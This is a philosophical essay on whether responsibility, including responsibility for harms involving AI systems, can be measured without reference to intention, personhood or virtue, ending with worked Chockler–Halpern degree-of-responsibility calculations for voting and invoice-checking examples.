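# Can responsibility be measured without appeal to intention, personhood or virtue?

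## What responsibility means and what measuring it would require

Responsibility is the relation between a party and what it has done, has brought about or is in charge of. Moral philosophers and lawyers study it because it helps determine who deserves blame, who has to pay for a loss and whom a court may punish. On the usual view, it belongs only to beings that form intentions, count as persons and have a character that can be good or bad. On a rival view, it depends on how the parts of a system connect and what each part does, and an outsider could measure it without asking what anybody meant. People drawn to the rival view disagree about whether to measure the party's link to the outcome or the party's abilities.

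The word "responsible" has several meanings, though, and a measure of one may tell us nothing about another.

### One word, several senses

In 1967 the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished these meanings of responsibility with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night of the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship. He was rumoured to be insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions. The courts found him responsible for his negligence and for the loss of life, and he is morally responsible for the deaths too. Each sentence uses "responsible" correctly, but the word's meaning changes from one to the next.

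The captain's duty to keep people safe is his role-responsibility. Hart used "role" loosely, so if two friends go climbing and agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, each has a responsibility in this sense. A soldier ordered to pick up a piece of litter has a duty, but we would hardly call it one of his responsibilities. Hart's best guess was that "responsibility" suits duties that need care and attention over a long time.

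To say that the captain was responsible for losing the ship is to assign causal responsibility, which means only that he brought the loss about. The captain said exceptional winter storms were responsible, and he could use the word that way because this sense doesn't require a mind and applies to storms, animals and events. The courts were concerned with liability-responsibility, which means that the captain can be punished or made to pay compensation. Liability-responsibility also has a moral form, in which he is open to blame. Hart noticed that tense is a clue to which sense is meant. Saying that a living man *was* responsible for the wreck is a claim about causes, while saying that he *is* responsible for it is a claim about liability.

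The doctors were judging capacity-responsibility, which Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, describe as having psychological capacities such as understanding, reasoning and self-control. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds two capacities at the core of Hart's position: a cognitive capacity to understand what is relevant to one's action and a volitional capacity to direct one's own behaviour. She traces the idea back at least to Aristotle.

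Hart's story also mentions that the captain "was not a responsible person". This is the virtue sense, in which calling someone responsible is praise. Hart classed it under role-responsibility because a responsible person takes duties seriously. Boxer argues, with good reason, that it should be classed separately. The opposite of having a role-responsibility is not having it, while the opposite of being a responsible person is being irresponsible, which requires having duties to neglect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists responsibility as a virtue separately from the responsibilities that come with a role. A measure that makes no appeal to virtue cannot measure responsibility in this sense.

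At about the same time as Hart, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg was drawing up a longer list of the senses of "responsibility". Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, credits both with showing that writers on the subject often argued at cross-purposes, even with themselves. These writers shifted from one sense to another without noticing, and so made improbable claims that went unchallenged. This confusion is even easier with numbers. If someone calculates a figure for causal responsibility and labels it "responsibility", the next reader can mistake it for a share of the blame.

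Philosophers also distinguish kinds of moral responsibility. Gary Watson separated attributability, where an act reflects the agent, from accountability, where others may blame or sanction the agent for it. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, added answerability, where others can ask the agent for reasons. Talbert (2016), in a review of Shoemaker's book *Responsibility from the Margins*, explains that attributability concerns the agent's character, answerability the agent's judgement, and accountability the agent's regard for other people. A psychopath can be responsible in the first sense without the other two, since we may despise him for his cruelty even if he cannot see other people's interests as reasons. Smith (2012), in a reply also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that answerability is the only kind. If she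 is right, a measure of moral responsibility has a single target, but if Shoemaker is right, a single score would combine three different things.

### Why minds come into it

Two examples from *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) illustrate the case for intention. In the first, a scientist is carrying a glass tube of toxins when a fly gets into her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. In the second, she belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose. She causes the same deaths with the same toxin in both cases, but we hold her morally responsible only in the second.

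Most later work starts from the explanation in P. F. Strawson's 1962 paper "Freedom and Resentment". According to the entry on *Moral Responsibility* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strawson held that resentment and gratitude respond to the quality of other people's will towards us, so an accidental injury and a malicious one call for different reactions even when they hurt equally. Knowledge matters as well as intention. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect has caused it, but it is doubtful whether she is to blame. Criminal law follows the same pattern. In *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, Hart observed that advanced legal systems make liability to serious punishment depend on mental conditions, and excuse people who were unconscious or who mistook the physical consequences of their movements.

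Personhood matters to whether something can be held responsible at all. An adult with an excuse can still be blamed on other occasions, but a very young child is exempt, because nobody can reasonably demand better of it. Porter and colleagues treat AI systems as exempt too. No legal system recognises them as legal persons, and the paper argues that they are not moral agents either, because they cannot choose not to act as they do. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* offers another reason: there is no point in blaming something that other people's reactions cannot affect. Being affected is not enough to make something responsible, since dogs feel pain and we still don't hold a dog responsible when its tail knocks over a vase.

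Personhood in this sense extends beyond human beings. Companies are legal persons. Porter and colleagues also count institutions as moral agents, but only because an institution's agency reduces to that of its human members, who can choose.

Many accounts of blame require the agent to have a character that an act can reveal, though that character need not be good. Watson used the term "aretaic appraisal" for judging what virtues or vices a person's thought and conduct show. A thermostat that fails on a cold night shows neither, so it can't be blamed on these accounts.

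Some philosophers reject the idea that blame is a response to a guilty mind. In 1930, Moritz Schlick wrote that asking who is responsible means asking where a motive should be applied, that is, whom to reward or punish to improve behaviour. J. J. C. Smart defended a similar view in 1961. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records two objections to this approach, which might seem to offer a basis for measurement. R. Jay Wallace objected that such accounts leave out the attitude in blame, which is directed only at the wrongdoer. Critics also point out that treating someone known to be innocent as blameworthy could occasionally be useful. Schlick's account is a further problem for anyone hoping to leave minds out, because it still works through motives.

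### The responsibility gap

In most of this debate, philosophers and lawyers were arguing about people. In 2004 Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel's computing centre, extended it to machines. *The responsibility gap* starts from a familiar condition that a person is responsible only if they have control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives.

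With ordinary machines this works well enough. The operating manual describes what the machine will do, which transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. Even a candle has an implicit manual. If a householder uses a candle properly and burns the house down, the householder is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no one expects a candle to explode.

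A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagined an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, which makes him miss a meeting and costs a good deal of money. Because the lift has been adjusting its own settings to the building's traffic, the manufacturer could not have predicted what it would do that day. Better programming would not remove the problem, because in reinforcement learning a system improves by trial and error, and some errors are part of that process. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them, and he called these cases the responsibility gap.

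Matthias conceded in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers, which seems to restore a fair part of the responsibility his argument removed. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further and argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. It also explains that humans have causal responsibility because they make these systems, and that developers have role-responsibility because they have duties. The supposed gap is that there is no culprit, not that the culprit is hard to find, as when you step in chewing gum and the person who dropped it is long gone.

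The gap arises because the conditions for responsibility include control and knowledge. Without those conditions, something could always be held responsible, since every harm has causes. Morales (2025) proposes roughly this in *When Machines Break The Law*, assigning a quantified share of the liability to each causal actor, whether a data set, a software module, a human operator or the AI itself.

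### Structural states and measurement

Such proposals treat responsibility as a structural state, a property that depends only on a system's causal relations and organisation and that we can describe without mentioning motives, character or moral standing. A fire alarm's wiring, for example, determines which sensors can set off which bells, regardless of what the installers intended.

Strawson's followers have a reason to doubt that responsibility is like this. On one influential reading of his paper, we have to understand the idea of being responsible through our practice of holding one another responsible, and that practice does not depend on first finding that people are responsible. Wallace accepts that there are facts about responsibility but holds that they depend on the practice. If either view is right, we could not determine an agent's responsibility by examining the agent alone,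 just as we cannot learn what a banknote will buy by examining its paper and ink.

An invented example shows what measuring responsibility would involve, and later sections use it for calculations. A firm uses three AI checkers to examine its invoices. Each decides independently whether to approve an invoice, and the firm pays if at least two approve. A false invoice arrives, all three approve it, and the firm pays. If any one of them had refused, the firm would still have paid.

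To measure the checkers' responsibility, we first need to define it as a quantity, because "responsibility for the payment" is too vague. It might mean how much an approval contributed to the payment, or how well a checker can recognise a false invoice and act on that recognition. Checkers could easily rank differently on these two measures. For example, a careless checker and a careful one that happened to slip contributed the same approval, but the careful one would score higher on the second measure.

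The quantity also needs a scale. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as a threshold that a party meets by being a cause, even if it was neither the only cause nor the most important one. This gives only two values, yes and no, so ranking the checkers would require a finer scale. Saying that one checker is twice as responsible as another would require a scale with a true zero. Celsius has no true zero, so twenty degrees is not twice as hot as ten. Morales's shares must meet a different requirement, because shares of a liability have to add up to the whole.

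Measuring responsibility also requires a repeatable procedure: two investigators with the same records should arrive at the same figure, or close to it. They won't if one lists only the three checkers while the other includes the manager who set the two-approval rule. The records don't determine which parties to consider or which alternatives to compare with what happened, so the procedure has to specify both.

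The hardest requirement is construct validity, the extent to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. A tape measure can give the circumference of a head to the millimetre without measuring intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as a Moral Agent* presents a matrix that combines a system's complexity, autonomy and predictability to turn philosophical distinctions into triggers for compliance audits. Even if two auditors agreed perfectly on all three, their scores might reflect how hard the system is to supervise rather than anything about moral agency. To find out, we would have to try the measure on cases where the answer is reasonably clear, such as the toddler or the scientist with the fly in her eye, and check whether it gives the right results.

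### Three claims

"Responsibility can be measured" could mean at least three things, and they are not equally ambitious.

The narrow claim is that responsibility can be measured in at least one sense. Causal responsibility is the obvious candidate, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an agent may count as causing an outcome under one theory of causation but not under another. One can accept the narrow claim and still think that blame cannot be measured at all.

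The middle claim is that the moral sense of responsibility can be measured without appeal to intention, personhood or virtue. The scientist is a difficult case for this claim, because a measure that ignores intention has to find some other difference between her accident and her crime. One approach is to express the mental conditions formally. Beckers's *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* does this with causal models, which are sets of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. Under its definition, the action must cause the outcome, and the agent must have been aware, in some form, of the possible moral consequences. The middle claim gains some support if a machine can meet the awareness condition simply by representing certain probabilities. But if awareness requires a mind, the formal definition still appeals to one.

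The strong claim is that once responsibility has a number, no value judgement remains. Morales leans this way when moving from measures of causal contribution to shares of liability. But liability concerns who should pay or be punished, and someone has to decide that it should follow causal contribution rather than the power to prevent the harm or the profit made from the system. Even if everyone agreed on exactly how much each checker contributed to paying the false invoice, someone would still have to decide who bears the loss, because the checkers have no money.

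## Choosing what to measure: a link to an outcome or a capacity

On the attribution view, the careless invoice checker and the careful one that made a mistake are equally responsible for the false payment, because only the link to the outcome counts. On the capacity view, the careful one is, oddly, more responsible, because it was better able to spot the lie. Other philosophers think neither comparison settles how responsible the checkers are, because they see responsibility as a status people give one another when they demand explanations and accept or refuse excuses.

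### The argument from links

Companies, crowds and software all cause harms that no single mind intended, and the victims still want to know who is responsible. Supporters of the attribution view argue that, since every harm has causes, responsibility should follow the causal link, which an investigator can trace without a theory of anyone's mental states.

In 2004 Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders separated morality from responsibility. On their account, a program that does harm can be a moral agent, and accountable for the harm, without being responsible for it. By "accountable" they mean only that the harm came from the program, not that anyone may blame it. Floridi returned to this "mind-less morality" in *Artificial agents and their moral nature* and concluded that there can be moral agents without free will, mental states or responsibility. This work is therefore weak support for measuring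 a machine's responsibility, because it explains how a machine can be a moral agent without being responsible.

Brey (2014) prefers to call artefacts moral factors rather than moral agents. He means that they are components of a network that have moral implications, much as a blind corner is a factor in a road accident.

Floridi went further in *Faultless responsibility* (2016), which deals with harm that arises from many small actions, none of them good or bad in itself. Suppose a manager sets the two-approval rule, a supplier ships a routine update to the checkers and a clerk leaves the payment queue running overnight. Nobody has done wrong, yet together they let a false invoice through. Di Stasio, Buda and Primiero (2026), in *Criteria for a theory of functional responsibility for AI as sociotechnical systems*, argue that intentions don't help in such a case because someone who intends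 a step does not necessarily intend everything it causes, and two people who each intend a step do not necessarily intend what the steps cause together. Floridi proposed starting instead with the people affected, and assigning full moral responsibility by default to every causally relevant agent in the network, whatever it intended. Further facts can override this default.

Holding the clerk fully responsible seems unfair, and Floridi anticipated the complaint. Di Stasio and colleagues report that he had two answers. The law already imposes strict liability, which doesn't require fault, and people take more care when they know they will be responsible by default. These answers defend treating the clerk as responsible, but they don't show that he was responsible before anyone treated him that way. The appeal to greater care also works only for parties that can foresee the treatment and adjust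 their conduct. The manager and the supplier can do that, but the defence doesn't cover the checkers unless they can too. It also makes the attribution view depend on abilities it was supposed to do without.

Di Stasio and colleagues avoid the problem by dropping the word "moral". Their functional responsibility records only what each part of a system contributed to the outcome, by relating what the part received to what it passed on. The parts include people, programs and data sets. A machine can be responsible in this sense without having any morality, and many parts can share responsibility for one outcome. An algorithm should be able to compute each part's degree of responsibility, but they have not yet provided the formal operator for doing so. People in the system can also be morally responsible, but the functional score doesn't establish that they are.

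A further requirement is that every outcome must trace back to at least one part. If a system is too opaque to trace, the outcome traces back to somebody's decision to build it with opaque methods. This requirement would eliminate the responsibility gap by definition, but it only closes a gap in the records. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, reject the idea that identifying every causal connection could solve Matthias's problem.

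### The sun and the candle wax

The best objection to the attribution view is that it counts too many things as responsible. If the sun melts a candle, we may well say that the sun is responsible for the puddle of wax. Coeckelbergh and Loh (2020), in *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation*, call this a metaphor, because the sun cannot explain itself. When we call someone responsible for killing another person, we want the killer to explain himself and accept his guilt, and the sun can do neither, although it caused the puddle.

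Di Stasio and colleagues could agree, since they never claimed that a functional score was a moral one. That answer is safe, but it leaves them with only the narrow claim that some sense of responsibility is measurable.

Kiener gives a more ambitious reply in *AI and Responsibility* (2024): a person is morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. The sun can cause harm, but it isn't answerable because it has no obligations. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability because the person need not be at fault.

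In his main example, which comes from Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child. The driver was careful and could not have foreseen the accident, but he caused it, and everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against accidents. The child's parents may therefore ask him to explain himself, and he owes them an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and failed. He escapes blame if he can show that he took due care, whereas under strict liability in law his care would make no difference.

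David Shoemaker disagrees about this case. He thinks we are answerable for what reflects our judgement, and that the accident does not reflect the driver's judgement. The driver endorses no reason for hitting pedestrians and has no grounds for driving differently in future.

Kiener's reply builds on John Gardner's idea that a reason persists when we fail to satisfy it. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow or, if that is impossible, to make it up to them or apologise. In the same way, the driver's reason to protect pedestrians remains after the accident as a reason to do the next best thing. If he said that the death had nothing to do with him, he would show disrespect to the family and add to the harm. Answering their questions avoids this, and Kiener infers that the driver must be answerable. He presents the argument as an inference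 to the best explanation and admits that it is not conclusive.

A sceptic could agree that the driver owes the grieving family kindness and information, but deny that he is responsible for the death, since a witness to the accident might owe them the same. Kiener distinguishes the driver from an eyewitness, who gives a detached report, because the driver has to justify what he did. The distinction is real, but it will not persuade someone who thinks the driver has nothing to justify.

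Others may object that strict answerability isn't genuine moral responsibility, so the responsibility gap remains. Kiener replies that a gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. There is no gap over the movements of the planets, for example, because nobody needs to be responsible for them. Once people reliably answer for the harm they cause, he argues, it is unclear why we would still need to blame anyone, unless their answers reveal that somebody was at fault.

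Nearly everyone who builds, tests, regulates or uses an AI system has some obligation to guard against the harm it might do. Kiener therefore expects an abundance of responsible parties rather than a responsibility gap. In practice, nobody can question them all, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

Adding obligations answers the candle objection but makes responsibility harder to measure. Answerability is all or nothing, so a higher score for causal contribution cannot make someone more answerable. At most it affects how strong the obligation to answer is, or whom to ask first. The investigator also has to find out who had which obligations, and causal records alone can't show that. In the invoice case, the checkers have the job of catching false invoices only in the sense that a sieve has the job of catching lumps of flour. The manager who relies on them has the obligation.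 Kiener's account doesn't require bad intentions, but it still requires a mind, because an answer consists of reasons that justify what the party did, and the party must have had reasons and be able to give them.

### Responsibility without a culprit

The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young studied harms that, unlike the lorry driver's, can't be traced to one person's act. In her example, Sandy, a single mother, faces homelessness after a developer buys her building, although the people she deals with obey the law and mostly treat her decently. Young kept what she called the liability model for wrongs with an identifiable perpetrator and victim, but proposed a social connection model for injustice that results from many people's acceptable conduct. Under this model, everyone who takes part in the process that produces the injustice shares a responsibility to change it, but nobody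 is to blame for having taken part.

Young's account resembles the attribution view in that it applies without fault and rests on a connection, but the connection is to a continuing process. Young did not require proof that a particular landlord's conduct had harmed Sandy, and she did not make responsibility proportional to causal contribution. Power to change the process also matters. A city planner who did almost nothing to cause Sandy's trouble may have a large responsibility to address it, yet a score based on past contributions would rank the planner near the bottom.

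Young's critics have questioned whether responsibility divides into two models, but *Political Responsibility and Tech Governance* (2025) argues for sharpening the distinction in technology governance. A sharper distinction is useful for measurement because an auditor who has only the liability model and finds nobody liable will report that nobody is responsible.

In *Structural Responsibility*, Marin (2024) instead criticizes writers on structural injustice for picturing structures mainly as constraints that stop people from bringing about change. If she is right, a map of who is prevented from doing what would describe a structure incompletely, and an evaluator should not base a measure of responsibility on it.

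### The argument from capacity

The capacity view rests on an argument about fairness. When we blame people, we imply that they should have recognised a reason to act differently and followed it. It is unfair to demand this of anyone who could not recognise the reason or could not act on it. So only a being with both abilities can be responsible in the sense that makes it open to blame. R. Jay Wallace gave an influential defence of this argument in 1994. The capacity view deals with small children better than the attribution view does, because a toddler with a box of matches can cause as much damage as an adult but lacks these abilities.

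John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza reached a similar view through a thought experiment by Harry Frankfurt. A neuroscientist stands ready to interfere with a man's brain if the man shows any sign that he won't perform a certain act. The man performs it of his own accord, so the neuroscientist never intervenes. The man could not have done otherwise, yet he still seems responsible. Fischer and Ravizza concluded that responsibility depends on how the act actually came about. They required guidance control, which Di Stasio and colleagues break into two conditions. The process that produced the decision must be able to recognise reasons and bring about the action they support. The agent must also have taken responsibility for that process, which makes it the agent's own.

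One can test the condition about reasons by varying the reasons and seeing whether the behaviour changes. The ownership condition is much harder to test without referring to minds, because taking responsibility for how one decides seems to require seeing oneself as someone who decides.

Accounts of the capacity view differ over which abilities to include. In Coeckelbergh and Loh's summary of the traditional conception, a responsible party must be autonomous and able to communicate and judge. Autonomy covers knowledge of consequences, awareness of context, personhood and some scope of influence. Judgment covers reflection, rationality and a grasp of institutions such as promising and trust. They hold that these abilities come in degrees and that responsibility must therefore come in degrees too. That should help anyone building a scale, but the list includes personhood, so an evaluator who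 scored a system against all of it would be measuring personhood as well.

Christian List and Philip Pettit, writing about organised groups, set only three conditions for an agent to be fit to be held responsible: it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand and judge the options, and has the control required to choose between them. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai 2024) applies these conditions to AI. A language model arguably faces a moral choice whenever someone prompts it, and can arguably judge one possible text to be better than another. Dai argues that AI systems still fail on control, because a system can represent a moral judgement without being able to act on it. How far this argument applies depends on what people allow the system to do. A model that can release or block a payment has much more control over a firm's money than one that only comments on invoices.

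The best objection to the capacity view is that measuring an ability does not show who caused a particular harm. Suppose the firm owned a fourth checker, better than the other three, which was switched off when the false invoice arrived. It would have the highest capacity score but no connection with the payment.

Defenders of the capacity view can reply that capacities determine who can be responsible, while a further condition determines what they are responsible for. Their accounts already include such a condition, since guidance control concerns the process that actually produced the act, and List and Pettit's control condition relates an agent to its options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* reports that most analyses require both a causal connection and knowledge of the possible consequences. As accounts of moral responsibility, the attribution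 and capacity views therefore each need part of the other.

That does not help much with choosing a measure, because the two quantities still have to be combined into one figure. If one party has half the ability and all the causal influence, and another has all the ability and half the influence, multiplying the two quantities gives them equal scores. But neither the argument from links nor the argument from fairness gives us a reason to multiply.

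The fairness argument also starts from a value judgement, that it is unjust to blame someone who lacks certain abilities. Someone with a different idea of justice could pick different abilities. We cannot decide which abilities matter by measuring, but once we have agreed on them, we may be able to measure them all without arguing about values again.

### Being responsible and holding responsible

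The attribution and capacity views both assume that a party is or is not responsible before anyone reacts to what it did. Oimann and Tollon describe this as giving priority to being responsible. Many of Strawson's followers instead give priority to holding responsible. They think there is no prior fact for resentment, gratitude and similar reactions to detect, so an instrument that bypassed those reactions would have nothing to measure. It is less certain that Strawson himself meant this, since he never used the phrase "holding responsible" in his paper or explicitly said that he was reversing the order.

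Wallace belongs on this side too, although he supplied the fairness argument for capacities. He holds that the abilities matter because of the norms of our practice.

If our practice of holding people responsible settles who is responsible, it seems that the practice cannot be wrong. Yet if most people began to hold young children morally responsible, it would be absurd to conclude that the children had become so. A capacity theorist can explain the mistake, since the children lack the relevant abilities. Practice theorists usually reply that a reaction must also fit its object. Someone who mistakes a piece of wood in the water for a snake may be reasonably afraid, but the fear does not fit the wood. Similarly, blame would not fit a toddler.

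The reply works, but it concedes something to the other side. A fact about the wood makes the fear unfitting, so presumably a fact about the toddler makes the blame unfitting, most obviously a fact about the toddler's abilities. Practice theorists can still insist that our practice determines which facts are relevant. The two sides would then disagree about what explains what, but both would examine the toddler for the same abilities. Michael McKenna, who models responsibility on a conversation, argues that being responsible and holding responsible depend on each other, so neither comes first.

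In Antony Duff's account of criminal responsibility, to be responsible is to be held responsible by some person or body within a social practice, so we have to ask to whom someone is responsible as well as for what. Coeckelbergh and Loh want to go further, because Duff's account still starts from the agent. They draw on Emmanuel Levinas, for whom responsibility begins when another person makes a demand on me, so the answer to "Who is responsible?" is always "I am". They concede that this view is hard to apply to collective or global problems. It is even less suited to measurement, because a first-person answer gives an outside evaluator little help in comparing three checkers and a manager.

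The question of whether being responsible or holding responsible has priority also arises in writing on machines, though usually implicitly. Oimann and Tollon examined seven authors on the responsibility gap and sorted them by their language. They put those who ground responsibility in capacities such as autonomy or control in the "being" camp, and those who ground it in evolving practices in the "holding" camp. Robert Sparrow and Heather Roff give priority to being responsible and believe in the gap, arguing that nobody has enough control over a self-learning weapon. Johannes Himmelreich also gives priority to being responsible but denies the gap, arguing that a commander who cannot control the harm can still control the risk of it. Daniel Tigard gives priority to holding responsible and also denies the gap, arguing that our practices are flexible enough to adapt.

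Oimann and Tollon found nobody who gives priority to holding and still believes in the gap. The sample is only seven authors, and word choice is a rough guide to an author's metaphysics. John Danaher, for example, bases his argument on a human desire for retribution, but he is placed in the "being" camp because he says that blame usually depends on having the right capacities. Even so, the sorting helps explain why the two camps talk past each other. A survey of whom people blame would be relevant evidence on Tigard's view, but Sparrow could reply that the people surveyed are mistaken.

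A growing number of psychological studies find that people attribute moral responsibility to robots. This is awkward for the practice view, the view that responsibility consists of our reactions. Anyone who holds it has to either accept that robots may be responsible or explain why these reactions don't count.

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) borrows Wittgenstein's term and calls talk between a person and a language model a new type of language game, in which only the person applies norms. To make a commitment is to occupy a position in which others can challenge and sanction what one says, and in which one bears the consequences of losing one's entitlements. People assess a model's sentences in this way, but the model takes no part in the assessment. Fenoglio therefore places responsibility with the people and treats their impression of a responsible machine as a projection.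 Fenoglio calls this criterion positional and concludes that no behavioural test could show that a system meets it. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could put a machine in such a position.

No benchmark result could count against the argument, which Fenoglio says is by design. But the argument is more vulnerable to facts about people. Children gradually gain the standing to make promises and answer for them as they come to understand what others ask of them, which suggests that abilities influence who gets a position.

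Positions are also easier to observe than the argument might suggest, because an evaluator can find out who has to respond to a complaint about the false invoice, who can discipline whom and who bears the loss. These are facts about how the firm is organised, so a party's standing is close to a structural state. But it isn't fully one, because describing it requires words such as "entitlement" and "sanction", which already concern what people owe one another.

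Someone evaluating an AI system would therefore look for different evidence depending on which view they accepted.

| View | What to observe | What this would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution view | Which people and components contributed to the outcome, and how, using logs, code and the order of events | Whether any of them could recognise or follow a reason to act differently |
| Strict moral answerability | Who contributed to the harm and also had an obligation to guard against it | Differences in blame among those who have to answer |
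| Young's social connection model | Who takes part in the process that keeps producing the harm, and who has the power to change it | Who caused this particular harm |
| Capacity view | Whether the system recognises relevant reasons and changes its behaviour accordingly | Whether the system had anything to do with the harm |
| Practice view | Who has to answer complaints, who can impose sanctions and who bears them | Mistakes shared by everyone in the practice, and abilities that nobody has yet recognised |

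## Calculating responsibility from a causal model

The attribution view requires a way to express a causal link as a number. *Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, starts from the observation that someone who votes for the winner seems less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. Their measure, the degree of responsibility, runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how close an act came to being decisive. They deliberately leave out intentions, though they accept that moral questions seem to require them.

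### Variables and equations

In a standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so his rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers. Lawyers often use the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the act. On this test Suzy didn't break the bottle, because it would have broken anyway.

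To do better, an investigator first lists the things that could have gone differently. Five variables are enough here, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: Suzy throws (ST), Billy throws (BT), Suzy's rock hits the bottle (SH), Billy's rock hits it (BH) and the bottle shatters (BS). Next come the equations:

- SH = 1 if ST = 1, and otherwise 0.
- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, and otherwise 0.
- BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1, and otherwise 0.

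The equations work in only one direction, like instructions in a computer program. If Suzy throws, her rock hits, but smashing the bottle with a hammer doesn't make anyone throw. To find out what would have happened if Suzy hadn't thrown, we set ST to 0, whatever her reasons for throwing were, and solve the remaining equations. Her rock doesn't hit, Billy's does, and the bottle still shatters. The model leaves whatever made the children throw in the background, and nothing in the background can count as a cause.

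Halpern (2014) argues in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that defining causes with a causal model isn't circular, even though the model already contains causal information. The equations describe only what would happen if someone intervened to change a variable, and we still have to work out what actually caused the outcome. A modeller could give the bottle three states (intact, shattered by Suzy's rock, shattered by Billy's) and get the right answer at once, but Halpern thinks this "borders on cheating" because the modeller has to identify the culprit first.

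### Testing for a cause

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl repaired the but-for test by applying it in hypothetical circumstances. Suzy's throw made no difference to the outcome, but it would have if Billy had not thrown his rock. Billy's throw would also have made a difference if Suzy had not thrown hers, so the definition has to restrict which hypothetical circumstances are allowed.

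The definition of actual cause has several versions. In Halpern's 2014 version, an event X = x (such as ST = 1) is an actual cause of an outcome φ (such as BS = 1) if it meets the conditions below. An arrow means "set to" and ¬ means "not".

- **AC1.** X = x and φ both happened.
- **AC2.** We can split the variables into a group Z, which contains X and whatever carries its influence to the outcome, and a group W, which contains the rest, and find other settings x′ and w such that:
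  - (a) [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. With X changed and W set to w, the outcome doesn't happen.
  - (b) [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z*] φ, for every part W′ of W and every part Z′ of Z. With X back at its actual value, the outcome happens again, even if we make only some of the changes to W and hold any of the variables in Z at their actual values, z*.
- **AC3.** X contains nothing superfluous. This stops "Suzy threw and sneezed" from counting as a cause.

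For Suzy, we put BT in W and set it to 0. The bottle then survives if she doesn't throw, so (a) holds. If she does throw, it shatters whether or not Billy throws, even with the other variables held at their actual values, so (b) holds too.

For Billy, we set ST to 0 instead. If he doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so (a) holds again. But (b) requires the bottle to shatter when he throws even if we hold BH at its actual value, which is 0 because his rock never hit the bottle. If Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock doesn't hit, the bottle survives, so (b) fails. No other choice of W satisfies both conditions, so his throw was not a cause.

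### Counting the changes

An event that was not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. For a cause, the degree is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other variables we have to change before the outcome depends on that event. Holding a variable at its actual value doesn't count as a change.

In a 6–5 election every winning vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and each winning voter scores 1. At 11–0, five other people have to switch sides before any one vote decides the result, which gives 1/6. At 1001–0, 500 people have to switch, which gives 1/501. Anyone who voted for the loser scores 0.

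The invoice case works the same way. Let A1, A2 and A3 be 1 if a checker approves the invoice and 0 if it refuses. The firm pays (P = 1) if A1 + A2 + A3 is at least 2. All three approved, so changing A1 alone leaves two approvals and the firm still pays. But if we imagine that the second checker refused, the first checker's decision determines whether the firm pays. That took one change, so k is 1 and the first checker scores 1/2, as do the other two.

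If the third checker had really refused, the vote would have been 2–1 and either of the other two could have stopped the payment. Each approver would then score 1, and the third checker would score 0.

| Vote | Changes needed (k) | Score of each person or checker on the winning side | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election, 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Election, 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | about 1.83 |
| Election, 1001–0 | 500 | 1/501 | just under 2 |
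| Invoice, 3–0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Invoice, 2–1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

These scores are not shares, because they can add up to more than 1. If the false invoice was for £9,000 and the firm charged each checker's supplier that amount multiplied by the checker's score, it would collect £13,500 at 3–0 and £18,000 at 2–1. Calculating shares that add up to the whole requires another method, such as the Shapley value from game theory.

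Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, and engineers already use the number in roughly that way, without assigning blame. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes a chip that must grant every request and in fact grants one request three times. Each grant scores 1/3, so the chip could lose any two of them and still meet its specification. The exact calculation is intractable for all but very small systems, so engineers often look only for causes that score above some threshold.

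Oddly for a measure of responsibility, a firm could lower every checker's score just by adding more checkers. Suppose it adds two, keeps the two-approval rule, and all five checkers approve the invoice. Three of the other four would now have to refuse before any one approval was decisive, so each score falls to 1/4, even though the original three did exactly what they did before.

The formula is also open to question. Halpern calls it "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions 1/2^k as an alternative, which would give each voter at 11–0 a score of 1/32 instead of 1/6. Both formulas rank causes in the same order, but a checker at 3–0 is three times as responsible as a voter at 11–0 on the original formula and sixteen times as responsible on the alternative. The measure is therefore safer for ranking parties than for calculating how many times more responsible one is than another.

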